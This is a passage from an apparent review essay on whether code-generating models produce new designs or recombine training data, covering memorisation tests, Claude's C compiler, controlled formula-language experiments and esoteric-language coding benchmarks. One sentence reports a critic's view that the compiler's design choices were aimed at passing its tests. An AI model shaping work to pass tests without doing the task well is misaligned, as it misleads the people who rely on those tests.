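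Strange names could make any project harder to understand, so the researchers also disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) with or without the disguise. This check is weak because a loss in the same proportion as before would have been only four or five tasks. Even if memory explains the whole drop on the older tasks, the models kept between 75% and 92% of their original scores, so recall helped them but most of their successes did not depend on it.

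Fixing a bug normally leaves a project's design unchanged, so a generator has to build a large program from scratch to show what design it chooses.

### The Claude C compiler

In February 2026, Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how he set 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on a compiler for the language C. A compiler translates a program into instructions that a processor can carry out. Each copy claimed a task by writing a small file, did the work, merged it with the others' changes and started again in a new session. The copies used automatic tests to check whether they were making progress.

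When the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, all 16 hit the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then used GCC, an established compiler, for most of the kernel's files and Claude's compiler for the rest. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault was in the files Claude's compiler had compiled, and different agents could work on different files.

After two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000, the agents had written a compiler in 100,000 lines of Rust. It could build a working Linux for three types of processor and passed 99% of the tests in most test suites. The programs it produced were less efficient than those GCC produces with all its optimisations turned off.

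Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, read the code and called its design "LLVM-like". His examples concern the intermediate representation, the form in which a compiler holds a program between the source code and the machine instructions. Carlini had asked for one in static single assignment form, in which every variable receives a value only once. C programs reassign variables all the time:

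```
x = 1;
x = x + 2;
return x;
```

A simple translation keeps `x` in memory and reads or overwrites it at each step. LLVM has a step called Mem2Reg that replaces the variable with separate values, which later optimisations can handle more easily:

```
x1 = 1
x2 = x1 + 2
return x2
```

Claude's compiler uses Mem2Reg too. It also has GetElementPtr, LLVM's instruction for calculating the address of an item inside an array or record.

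Any compiler that met Carlini's request would have to convert reassigned variables and calculate such addresses, but it wouldn't have to use LLVM's names for these operations. The names are therefore better evidence of where the design came from than the operations are. Lattner goes further and writes that Claude "effectively translated large swaths" of LLVM and GCC into Rust. He bases this on reading the code and gives no measurement of the overlap. Carlini calls the project a clean-room implementation because the agents had no internet access, but a model can still recall its training data without it.

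Lattner compares the compiler to what a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project, and concludes, "I see nothing novel in this implementation." He also thinks several design choices were aimed at passing the tests, and doubts that the compiler will work well on programs unlike those in its test suite. This second criticism is separate from copying, since a faithful copy of LLVM's design would probably have been more general.

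In *An LLM generated C compiler*, Jones similarly found that the compiler handled correct programs well but was very poor at detecting certain errors in faulty ones. He attributes this to the training data, since most published C code doesn't contain such errors. Another possible explanation is that Carlini had the agents test the compiler on established projects such as SQLite and Redis, which already worked, so the agents had little reason to make it good at rejecting faulty code.

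### How much the compiler proves

The compiler clearly shows a generator reusing a known architecture. It is much weaker evidence that the generator could not have produced a new one, partly because Carlini asked for a conventional product. The compiler had to be compatible with GCC, compile existing software and support several kinds of processor. Carlini also chose the general form of the intermediate representation, though he says he gave no details on how to build it. Jones suspects that the prompts contained many expert instructions, but outsiders can't check because Anthropic hasn't released the prompts.

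*Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (2026) describes a later project with similar constraints, in which agents wrote a second C compiler, jcc, in about 123 hours. The specification prohibited them from translating or linking the source code of LLVM or its C compiler, Clang. But it required jcc to accept the same commands as Clang and to export programs in LLVM's intermediate representation. Such requirements give engineers good reason to stay close to LLVM's design.

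Human engineers reuse designs too. Lattner says he learned from GCC when he built Clang, and considers it ridiculous to criticise Claude's compiler for learning from earlier ones. Most working compilers share the same broad structure because it is effective and universities teach it. If a human team had delivered this compiler, nobody would conclude that its members couldn't invent anything.

Judging whether Claude is more conventional than people would require giving several human teams the same request and comparing the designs, which nobody did. *ProgramBench* (2026) is a partial substitute, because it compares existing open-source programs written by people with agents' attempts to rebuild them. The agents organised their code markedly differently, with longer functions and more of the program in single large files. Agents therefore don't always reproduce the structure that people chose,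 but the finding doesn't show inventiveness either, because large files and long functions are hardly a new architecture.

### Default output and the limit of ability

A generator's default output is what it usually writes for an ordinary request. The limit of its ability is what it can write when somebody asks for something new, rewards novelty, or takes many samples. The two can differ greatly. For example, Codex solved the scrambled-string problem in only one of 200 samples.

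An experiment with AlphaCode shows that the default can shift easily. One contest problem gives a prime number P and asks for two different numbers, a and b, that leave the same remainder when they divide P. A program can search for them in a loop, or it can output 2 and P − 1, which both leave a remainder of 1 for any prime from 5 upwards. For 7, these numbers are 2 and 6.

AlphaCode's prompts included a tag for the type of problem. When its developers changed the tag from "brute force" to "number theory", the number of correct solutions rose from 9 to 29, and the number of perfect solutions without a search loop rose from 3 to 12. The model could already write both kinds of program, and the tag changed how often it wrote each. Jangra and Muresan found a similar effect when they asked a model for solutions unlike its earlier ones. But neither experiment identified a new algorithm, nor did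 Sohail and Ali's request for novel sorting programs.

The studies of Copilot and AlphaCode's solutions and the compiler project all measured what models produce by default. The memory tests on StarCoder2 and SWE-bench explored how much a model can be made to recite. No model in this work was asked for a new design or rewarded for one. In the compiler project, an original intermediate representation would have earned no extra credit on the tests and would have given the agents more ways to fail them.

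The evidence therefore supports the weaker form of the interpolation argument, at least for conventional requests. A programmer who asks for a standard product should expect a standard design, although most of the code's text will be new. Testing the strong form, that generators cannot produce new designs, requires experiments in which a familiar design is not good enough.

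## Tests in which the training programs are fully known

Researchers who control the training data can leave certain programs out of it and then set problems that require those programs. Voigt and colleagues did this with their miniature language, in the most direct comparison of interpolation and extrapolation in program writing. Others have withheld kinds of ordinary code or combinations of simple procedures.

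### A language with seven million programs

The programs in the miniature language are formulas with one input, x. They can add, subtract, multiply and divide, and apply five functions (sine, cosine, exponential, logarithm and square root), with at most six operators in total. The language has no loops, conditions or written constants, but a program can construct some constants, since x − x is 0 and exp(x − x) is 1. Voigt and colleagues listed every such formula, discarded those that rarely give a valid number for inputs between −10 and 10, and kept about 7 million.

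For each problem, a network receives 1,000 pairs of inputs and outputs and has to write a program that turns the inputs into the outputs. The researchers trained small transformers, with 2 to 8 layers, on 1 million programs and tested them on 1,000 others. An answer counts as correct if its outputs match on all 1,000 inputs, even if its formula differs from the original. The scores are averages over five training runs.

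### One program in two spaces

Each program has a position in a space of behaviours and another in a space of structures. A program's behavioural position is its list of outputs on a fixed set of inputs, standardised by subtracting the average output from each one and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the outputs spread. The table shows this calculation for the program x × x + x on five inputs, with two other programs for comparison.

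| Program | Outputs for −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | After standardising |
|---|---|---|
| x × x + x | 2, 0, 0, 2, 6 | 0, −0.91, −0.91, 0, 1.83 |
| x × x − x | 6, 2, 0, 0, 2 | 1.83, 0, −0.91, −0.91, 0 |
| x × (x + exp(x − x)) | 2, 0, 0, 2, 6 | 0, −0.91, −0.91, 0, 1.83 |

The first and third programs compute the same function, so they have the same position. The second is some distance away. Standardising also removes differences of scale, so x and x + x have the same position although they compute different functions. A program's position therefore depends on the shape of its graph.

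The researchers find a program's structural position by cutting its syntax tree into small overlapping pieces and counting them. In simplified form, x × x + x has two pieces: a plus sign above a multiplication and an x, and a multiplication sign above two x's. The program x × x − x shares the second piece, so it is close to the first program. The third program does the same thing as the first but shares neither piece, so it is further away.

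In both spaces, Voigt and colleagues reduce the numbers that represent each program to 32 and measure straight-line distance. They find the centre of all the programs and draw a boundary around it that encloses 80% of them. The networks train on programs inside the boundary. An interpolation test uses other programs from inside, and an extrapolation test uses programs from the outer 20%.

### New structures and new behaviours

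Networks did worse on programs with new structures, but not on programs with new behaviours.

| Test programs | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure inside the boundary | 18.8% | 36.0% | 41.6% |
| Structure outside the boundary | 13.0% | 25.9% | 30.5% |
| Behaviour inside the boundary | 13.1% | 29.0% | 35.9% |
| Behaviour outside the boundary | 13.1% | 30.0% | 36.6% |

In this task, each request is a list of inputs and outputs, so a request for a program with new behaviour is itself unfamiliar. The first premise of the interpolation argument predicts that answers get worse as requests move away from the training data, but the behavioural test found no such decline. The structural test, which bears on the second premise about the programs a network writes, found a clear decline.

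Voigt and colleagues describe the drop in pass@1 from familiar to structurally new problems as over 30%. This is a relative change, and the absolute drop was 5.8 percentage points from an already low score. With ten attempts, the absolute gap grew to 11.1 points, while the relative gap shrank slightly to 27%. A network with ten attempts at a structurally new problem still did better than a network with one attempt at a familiar one.

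Every program outside the boundary uses the same nine operators as the programs inside it. By Marcus's definition, they are all new combinations within the training space, a case his proof didn't cover. The experiment shows that such combinations can be harder for a network but not impossible. It doesn't involve new algorithms in the usual sense, because a formula with six operators and no loops is hardly complex enough to contain one.

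Voigt, Kahlmeyer and colleagues (2025) earlier tested several published transformers that recover formulas from data, in *Analyzing Generalization in Pre-Trained Symbolic Regression*. Those models also did well on problems like their training data and consistently worse on others.

### Other explanations for the drop

The outer programs may be harder to write. Voigt and colleagues compared scores on two different sets of programs but didn't train a network on outer programs to see how well it would then do on them. Without that comparison, it's impossible to tell how much of the 5.8 points comes from unfamiliarity.

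Programs of the same size can differ in difficulty. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained language models to solve puzzles by writing an arithmetic expression with a given value. The training covered every pattern of three operators. Their smallest model was right 88% of the time when it divided one pair of numbers by another, as in (A + B)/(C + D), but only 61% of the time when it divided a single number by an expression of three, as in A/(B − C/D).

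Length is a less likely explanation, although Voigt and colleagues mention longer programs as one kind of new structure. Their grammar allows about 12.6 million formulas with up to six operators, and 12 million have exactly six. The region inside the boundary must therefore contain many programs of the maximum length. The networks also solved a roughly constant share of problems at each length.

On the other hand, the scoring may hide part of the loss, because a network can solve a structurally new problem by writing a familiar program that does the same thing. If x × (x + exp(x − x)) lay outside the boundary and x × x + x inside it, a network could answer with the second and get full credit. Networks solved 13.0% of these problems, but they may have written new structures less often than that. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) gives a related warning that many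 positive results for models that answer directly may be artefacts of how researchers built the benchmark.

Voigt and colleagues repeated the experiment with only the shortest program for each behaviour, which removes most of these duplicates from the training data. The relative drop on new structures grew to 56%, but the scores were very low. Pass@1 fell from 0.4% to 0.2%, and pass@10 from 3.7% to 1.6%. Scores again did not drop on new behaviours.

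The best pass@1 on any test in the repeat was about 2%, compared with about 30% in the main experiment. The researchers conclude that the networks had relied heavily on seeing the same function written in several ways. That is plausible, but the repeat also used a tenth as many training programs, which would have lowered the scores anyway.

### Frequencies, model size and nearness

In another experiment, the kinds of program stayed the same and only their frequencies changed. One training set gave extra weight to programs with unusual structures, and another to programs with unusual behaviours. A third, the varied set, sampled evenly from all distinct behaviours and included different ways of writing programs with the same behaviour. The test programs are the same within each column of the table, so differences within a column come from the training data.

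| Training set | Varied test | Behaviour test | Structure test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 19.3% | 18.9% | 19.5% |
| Unusual behaviours | 9.9% | 30.5% | 10.6% |
| Unusual structures | 15.5% | 13.2% | 18.4% |

Training on the varied set gave nearly the same pass@1 on all three tests. Training on the set with unusual behaviours gave the best single score, but only about half the varied set's score on the varied test. A poor mix of familiar programs can thus lower a network's score more than the move to new structures did. A code generator that fails on an unusual request may have been trained on too few programs of the right kind, rather than none.

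Larger networks did better on every test, but the gap between familiar and new structures did not close. The gains were log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in computation added about the same number of percentage points. If each increase added three points, for example, a gain of 30 points would take 10 billion times as much computation. Familiar problems showed the same log-linear gains, so slow improvement is not specific to extrapolation. The range of network sizes was narrow, and the largest network, with 8 layers and a width of 384, has only about 14 million weights if its layers are standard.

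Voigt and colleagues also measured how far each test program was from its nearest training program. When the test and training distributions matched, this distance was about the same for solved and unsolved problems. When the distributions differed, solved problems were closer on average than unsolved ones. The researchers take this as a sign that networks retrieve and blend nearby examples instead of building programs from first principles.

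Formulas near the training examples may also be easier to write. A simple, common kind of formula has many neighbours, but it may be easy for unrelated reasons. The analysis doesn't adjust for difficulty, so it can't separate the two effects. The behavioural test also fits poorly with the idea that the network blends nearby behaviours, because such a network should have done worse outside the boundary. It could have avoided this if the outer behaviours happened to be easier, but the experiment didn't compare their difficulty either.

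The failures give this reading some support. Only 20 to 26 of the 1,000 test problems in each set led to invalid formulas, and many wrong answers came close to the required outputs, although a program that is only close would still fail its tests. The networks often found roughly the right behaviour without the exact structure, as one would expect from blending.

The researchers extend their conclusion to the largest code generators. They think a training set the size of the internet contains a close neighbour of almost any benchmark problem, so what looks like reasoning is often "just dense manifold interpolation". This is a conjecture, because they did not measure distances for such models. They also list as a limitation that their own networks wrote each answer directly, without reasoning in intermediate steps, running programs or searching.

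### Withholding kinds of ordinary code

In an older study, *SimSCOOD* (2024), Hajipour, Yu and colleagues used real code and made the comparison that Voigt and colleagues left out. They took four models already trained on large code collections and fine-tuned them for two tasks, writing code from a description and repairing faulty code. Each time, they withheld about 3% of the fine-tuning examples and tested the model on programs of the withheld kind. They then compared its score with that of a model fine-tuned on all the examples, so the difficulty of the test programs doesn't affect the comparison.

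The withheld programs had lengths within a set range, contained a particular language element such as `true`, or had similar meanings according to a learned embedding. The table shows the share of the full-data score that remained when models wrote code from descriptions. CodeT5+ has 770 million weights and Code Llama has 13 billion. LoRA fine-tunes a model by freezing its original weights and training a small number of added ones.

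| Withheld programs | CodeT5+, all weights trained | CodeT5+, LoRA | Code Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle lengths | 50% | 71% | 72% |
| Shortest or longest | 5% | 26% | 24% |
| A language element | 48% | 69% | 65% |
| Similar meaning | 40% | 56% | 57% |

Withholding 3% of the examples caused large losses, even though the models' original training data included similar code. The losses were smaller when the original weights stayed frozen, which suggests that fine-tuning had partly suppressed the models' earlier abilities. Restoring half of the withheld examples returned Code Llama's score to between 63% and 94% of its full-data level. Some of these failures therefore reflect a change in a model's usual output more than a limit on what it can produce.

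The scoring was stricter than in the miniature language. An answer had to match the reference program token for token, so a correct program written differently counted as a failure, for example if a model avoided `true` by writing an equivalent expression. Even with all the fine-tuning data, Code Llama matched only 28% of the reference programs.

The study does not consistently support the idea that new structures are harder than new behaviours. When Code Llama wrote code from descriptions, withholding a language element lowered its score less than withholding a meaning. But in the repair task, it kept 44% of its score when a language element was withheld, compared with 70% when a meaning was withheld.

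### Combining learned procedures

In *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms*, Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network that knows every part of a procedure can learn the whole from a few examples. They trained transformers from scratch on invented tasks.

In one task, PEN, the input is a row of short words. From a word such as `ab4fq`, the network has to find the word that begins with the last two characters, `fq`, and output that word's right-hand neighbour. It then continues from the word it found. False matches among the neighbours make it easy to follow the wrong trail. The network also trained on simpler tasks, such as copying a row of words and following the trail without outputting the neighbours. Together, these tasks contain every operation PEN needs.

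A network with 150 million weights learned all the simpler tasks, but it needed about a million examples to learn PEN, roughly ten times as many as all the simpler tasks together. Training on the simpler tasks hardly helped, which suggests that the network learned PEN from scratch instead of reusing what it had already learned. Three other tasks, including multiplying long numbers, also needed more examples than their parts combined. By contrast, a simple search program that was given the parts as ready-made operations worked out PEN from a single example.

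The result fits the view that new combinations are hard for networks, but part of the difficulty came from having to produce the answer without writing out intermediate steps. A smaller network learned PEN from 300,000 examples when Thomm and colleagues also trained its middle layers to predict the intermediate matches. The larger network, without this extra training, scored 0% after the same number of examples.

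They also tested the language models of the time on PEN. Working through the problems in text, GPT-4 solved none of them, even when the prompt demonstrated each step. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length, solved 70% when the prompt described the method and asked for step-by-step reasoning.

### Writing out intermediate steps

Later controlled studies have produced conflicting results on how much written reasoning helps a model beyond its training data. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) reports that step-by-step reasoning in models trained from scratch broke down when the task, length or format differed from training.

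In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) got much better results with Qwen3-4B, a general language model with 4 billion weights. They fine-tuned it to carry out chains of operations on rows of symbols, such as duplicating a row, reversing it and then substituting a symbol. One version wrote down the row and the remaining operations after every step, while the other gave only the final answer. The table shows their accuracy on nine-step chains, which neither version had seen in fine-tuning.

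| Chains in fine-tuning | With written steps | Answer only |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 22.3% | 0.7% |
| Three steps | 79.3% | 5.1% |
| Three and five steps | 90.4% | 5.7% |

The researchers also withheld an operation from all the longer training chains, so that it appeared in training only on its own. When they withheld reversal, the model still solved 87.1% of nine-step chains with written steps, but only 5.5% without them. For the other four operations, accuracy with written steps was between 67% and 80%.

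Written steps help because they turn one unfamiliar problem into a series of familiar ones. Liang, Yuan and Zhou prove a limit on the expected loss, or risk, for a chain of T steps:

$$\text{risk of the final answer} \le \frac{Bk}{\log 2} \sum_{i=1}^{T} \text{risk at step } i$$

Here k is the number of tokens the model writes at each step, and B is the largest possible loss on a single token. The model can therefore solve a new chain reliably if it is reliable enough at every step. The sum covers situations like those in training, but if the steps themselves become unfamiliar, the limit needs another term.

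The results suggest that the steps did become harder. After training on three-step chains, the model solved 99.3% of new three-step chains. If its errors had been independent and equally likely at every step, it would have solved about 98% of nine-step chains, but it solved 79.3%. In a version of the experiment with withheld operations, accuracy on seven-step chains fell from 85.4% to 67.6% when the model did not write down the current row and the remaining operations.

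The request in this task lists the operations in order, so the task tests whether a model can carry out a new procedure. A programmer who wants a new design also needs the model to choose the operations. In the arithmetic puzzles that Park and colleagues used, the model has to choose operations that reach a target value using each of the given numbers once. For example, with the numbers 9, 3 and 1 and the target 4, one answer is 9/3 + 1.

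Park and colleagues removed the pattern A/B + C and 14 related patterns from the training puzzles, then trained a model with 1.5 billion weights by reinforcement learning. They compared it with the base model by sampling 1,024 answers to each test puzzle. On the ten puzzles that called for A/B + C, the number of correct answers with that pattern rose from 127 to 5,631, or from about 1% to 55% of attempts. The base model never used three of the related patterns correctly, while the trained model used them correctly 21, 438 and 619 times.

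The model thus learned when to use structures that its reinforcement learning had never rewarded. The base model could already write all of these structures, but did so at the wrong times. In the terms of the miniature language, this is closer to a change of frequency than to a move outside the support. The researchers knew the training puzzles, but they did not control the much larger collection of text from which the base model had learned.

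A model may need some practice in combining skills before reinforcement learning can extend that ability. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's ability from two-part problems to problems with three to five parts, but brought no improvement if the earlier training had contained only the separate skills. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) describes the opposite case, a model that had seen only chains of three functions. Reinforcement learning improved its use of the single functions, and helped far more with unseen combinations than with familiar ones.

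Two further experiments tested networks that search or run code while solving a problem. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) compares a new system with standard methods for inferring a rule from examples. All of them were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of problem, but the standard methods, and versions of the new system without search, failed to generalise to unfamiliar kinds. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain* (2025) reports that a network that ran its partial programs as it wrote them composed new solutions to ARC-style puzzles better than the methods it was compared with, one of which was extra training on each puzzle.

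## Known algorithms in unfamiliar programming languages

Outsiders can't withhold programs from a commercial model's training data, but they can ask the model to write in a rarely used programming language. A model trained on thousands of Python sorting programs may reproduce memorized code when asked for another. If its training data included almost no sorting programs in the requested language, it has to work out how to implement the algorithm with that language's basic constructs. Testing in a rare language therefore helps distinguish models that can apply an algorithm from those that can only reproduce code they were trained on.

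### Addition in eight symbols

The best known of these languages is Brainfuck, which Urban Müller created in 1993. It has only eight commands. A Brainfuck program works on a long row of cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255, and a pointer marks the current cell.

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| `>` and `<` | Move the pointer one cell right or left |
| `+` and `-` | Add 1 to the current cell or subtract 1 from it |
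| `,` and `.` | Read one character into the current cell or print it |
| `[` and `]` | Repeat the commands in between until the current cell is 0 |

Brainfuck has no variables and no command for adding two numbers. To add the first cell to the second, a programmer can write `[->+<]`, which repeatedly subtracts 1 from the first cell and adds 1 to the second until the first reaches 0. If the cells hold 2 and 3 and the pointer starts on the first, they end up holding 0 and 5.

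| Round of the loop | After `-` | After `>+<` |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3 | 1, 4 |
| 2 | 0, 4 | 0, 5 |

The first cell is now 0, so the loop stops with the sum in the second.

Adding two numbers that a user types in is much harder. The character 5 arrives as its code, 53, and the program has to print an answer of 12 as two characters. Sums above 255 and negative numbers don't fit in a cell, so the program has to store each number digit by digit and carry between digits with its own code. The algorithm is the addition that children learn at school, and in Python the whole task takes one line.

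### Familiar languages with altered rules

An older approach keeps the language and changes one of its rules. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, invented ThonPy, which is identical to Python except that it numbers the items of a list from 1 instead of 0. If `l` is the list 10, 20, 30, then `l[1]` is 20 in Python and 10 in ThonPy. They asked GPT-4 and three other models to write ThonPy programs and to predict what such programs would do. They also changed the rules of other tasks, for example by asking for addition in base 9.

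The models did consistently worse under the changed rules, though usually better than chance. GPT-4 generally passed simpler comprehension checks on the changes, so misreading the instructions doesn't explain most of its drop in accuracy. The models also did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10. In that comparison, how often a rule appears in training text seems to have mattered more than how much it differs from the usual one.

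In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave newer models the formal rules of a small C-like language and asked for the final values of a program's variables. In one version, they swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that `+` subtracted and `<` meant "greater than". In another, they replaced the symbols with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which a model would rarely have seen. The table shows the share of correct answers with one of the two notations they used for the rules.

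| Model and programs | Normal rules | Swapped meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-Qwen 32B, short programs | 95% | 3% | 77% |
| o3-mini, short programs | 100% | 63% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, short programs | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, long random programs | 69% | 39% | 47% |

Unknown symbols lowered the score of DS-Qwen, an open model, by 18 points, while familiar symbols with the wrong meaning lowered it by 92. Knowing a symbol's usual meaning hurt the model more than not knowing the symbol at all. Brainfuck may cause the same problem, since `<` compares two values in Python but moves the pointer in Brainfuck. Gemini followed the swapped rules almost perfectly in programs with a median of 19 lines, so the weakness isn't common to all language models. But Gemini showed it too when the median was 794 lines.

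Both altered-rule studies mostly tested models without tools, whereas a coding agent can run a program instead of having to work out what it does. Thimmaiah and colleagues also tested only how well models predict a program's results, and a model might be better or worse at writing code under new rules.

### EsoLang-Bench

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, March 2026) sets 80 programming problems in Brainfuck and four other "esoteric" languages, which people design as puzzles or jokes. Befunge-98 programs are two-dimensional grids that the computer can read in any of four directions. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. Unlambda programs consist entirely of functions applied to other functions, and Shakespeare programs read like plays. Each language can express any algorithm that Python can.

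The problems range from printing a greeting to finding the survivor when every k-th person in a circle drops out. A program had to pass six tests to count as correct. Sharma and Chopra gave five models a description of the language. In some conditions, they also provided three solved examples or up to five rounds of feedback from an interpreter, the program that runs the code. The feedback included the inputs and expected outputs of all six tests, so models that received it had more help than a programmer would usually get.

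Two of the models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved all 80 problems in both Python and JavaScript. No model reached 12% in the esoteric languages with any method. The table gives the best score for each language and the number of GitHub projects tagged with its name.

| Language | GitHub projects | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
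| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

In esoteric languages, the models solved only problems from the easiest 20. Giving the models solved examples raised the average score by only 0.8 percentage points, and drawing eight samples instead of one helped little. GPT-5.4 scored highest, solving nine problems (11.2%) with interpreter feedback.

The errors suggest that the models could often identify a suitable algorithm. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, most of GPT-5.4's programs were valid code, and Sharma and Chopra found that it typically chose the right kind of algorithm but translated it wrongly. One model's first attempt at adding two integers was `,>,[<+>-]<.`, which contains a correct addition loop. But on the input "5 7", the program reads the 5 and the space after it, adds their character codes (53 and 32) and prints U, which has code 85.

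In the other three languages, 70% to 100% of GPT-5.4's attempts failed before the program could start. Whitespace programs, for example, contained visible characters. The paper lists three of the 80 test problems as the solved examples for Whitespace, so a model could have scored 3.8% by copying them, yet all five models scored 0%. The Whitespace result therefore mainly reflects trouble producing a valid file and is weak evidence of how well the models handle algorithms.

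Sharma and Chopra attribute the collapse in scores mainly to a lack of training data. That explanation fits the ranking poorly, because Befunge-98 has the highest score but fewer projects than Brainfuck or Whitespace. The languages are also designed to be awkward to use, which may also contribute to the low scores. Sharma and Chopra argue that difficulty alone can't explain such low scores, because AI systems have solved olympiad mathematics. But an olympiad proof doesn't require keeping track of thousands of symbols without a mistake. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that determining the cause would require inventing a language of fixed difficulty and training models on different amounts of it.

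### The same problems for coding agents

Three months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested coding agents on the problems in four of the languages, leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. Each agent worked through all 80 problems in a workspace where it could save files and run programs any number of times. A problem counted as solved if one of the agent's three allowed submissions passed all six hidden tests. The table shows the share of problems solved. GPT-5.4 ran at its highest reasoning setting, xhigh.

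| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 87.5% | 80% | 80% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70% | 80% | 15% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5% | 5% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5% | 11.3% |

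The researchers ran every combination of agent and language three times, and the number of solved problems never varied by more than two between runs. The agents' scores differed far more than on SWE-bench Verified, where the same six models score between 73.0% and 79.6%.

In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the two strongest agents mostly avoided writing the language themselves. They used metaprogramming, which means writing a program whose output is another program. Opus wrote its first Brainfuck solutions by hand, and its hand-written attempt at adding two integers, 1,884 characters long, failed. It then wrote a Python program that produced 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed every test. A much simplified piece of such a generator might look like this:

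```
def add(a, b):
    goto(a); emit("[-")
    goto(b); emit("+")
    goto(a); emit("]")
```

The function `emit` adds symbols to the Brainfuck program, while `goto` tracks the pointer's position and writes the arrows needed to reach the target cell. With the pointer on cell 0, `add(0, 1)` produces `[->+<]`, and `add(0, 5)` produces `[->>>>>+<<<<<]`. The agent no longer has to count arrows, and if the addition is wrong, it can correct one function and regenerate the program. Opus kept its functions in a file and reused them for later problems.

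The instructions didn't suggest this approach. In Brainfuck, Opus used it only when the problems required multi-digit arithmetic. For Whitespace, Opus wrote an 84-line translator before the first problem, according to the paper's appendix. Sharma and colleagues contradict this on their project page, where they state that the agents solved Whitespace without a generator.

### Sources of the improvement

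Both studies tested GPT-5.4. In Brainfuck, it solved five problems with interpreter feedback and 79 as an agent. Several things changed at once, so the increase may not be due to its tools.

| | EsoLang-Bench | Agent study |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the answer | The model's reply was the program | The agent could write files, including programs in other languages |
| Trial runs | Up to five rounds of feedback | Unlimited, on inputs the agent made up |
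| Information about the scoring tests | Inputs, expected outputs and actual outputs | Results only |
| Scored attempts | One final program | Up to three submissions |
| Earlier work | Each problem started afresh | Files carried over from problem to problem |
| Language guide | Description with worked examples | Reference card with common patterns and pitfalls |

Most of these changes favoured the agents, but the hidden test inputs made their task harder. The two guides overlapped, although the agents' Brainfuck card gave more practical advice. It warned that reading and printing numbers was the most common source of errors, and recommended keeping a written map of the cells.

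To isolate the effect of metaprogramming, Sharma and colleagues required the two strongest agents to write Brainfuck directly. Opus solved 27 problems, down from 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29, down from 79. Scores in Befunge-98 also dropped sharply. When the researchers allowed generators but specified which language to write them in, GPT-5.4 solved 77 Brainfuck problems with JavaScript and 79 with Rust, so the benefit doesn't depend on Python. Opus solved 63 with JavaScript and 55 with Rust.

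Under the ban, GPT-5.4 lost 50 of the 74 problems it had gained between the two studies. The researchers enforced the ban by removing the shell, the command line where the agents ran scripts, so some of the drop may come from losing its other uses, such as testing a program on many inputs. The remaining gain, from five problems to 29, came without a generator, and any of the other changes in the table could have contributed to it.

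Opus did better as the researchers raised the limit on trial runs from 3 to 30 per problem, but Haiku stayed near the bottom even with unlimited runs. Kimi K2.5 had the same tools as the other agents but solved only four Brainfuck problems. Opus solved all of the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with about half as many tokens as Sonnet used, so it didn't succeed simply by writing more.

### Advice and working code

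The weaker agents may not have thought of writing a generator, or they may have been unable to build one that worked. Sharma and colleagues tested this by giving three of them help drawn from the strong agents' sessions. One version was written advice to treat Python as a compiler, store numbers digit by digit and correct the generator instead of its output. The other version added a small library of helper code. For Brainfuck, the library had functions for assigning cells, doing decimal arithmetic and printing numbers, and for Befunge-98 it had a simulator for testing programs. Neither version included solutions to the problems. The table shows how many of the 80 problems each agent solved.

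| Agent and language | No help | Advice | Advice and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Haiku 4.5, Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5, Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini gained almost nothing from learning the strategy, but a great deal from code that carried out its hardest parts. These two agents lacked a working generator. However, the Brainfuck library handled much of what made the problems difficult. An agent that can already read, add and print numbers of any length has little left to do in many of them. The helper code also came from agents that had worked on the same 80 problems, so it probably suits those problems better than others.

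### Unfamiliar territory or familiar work

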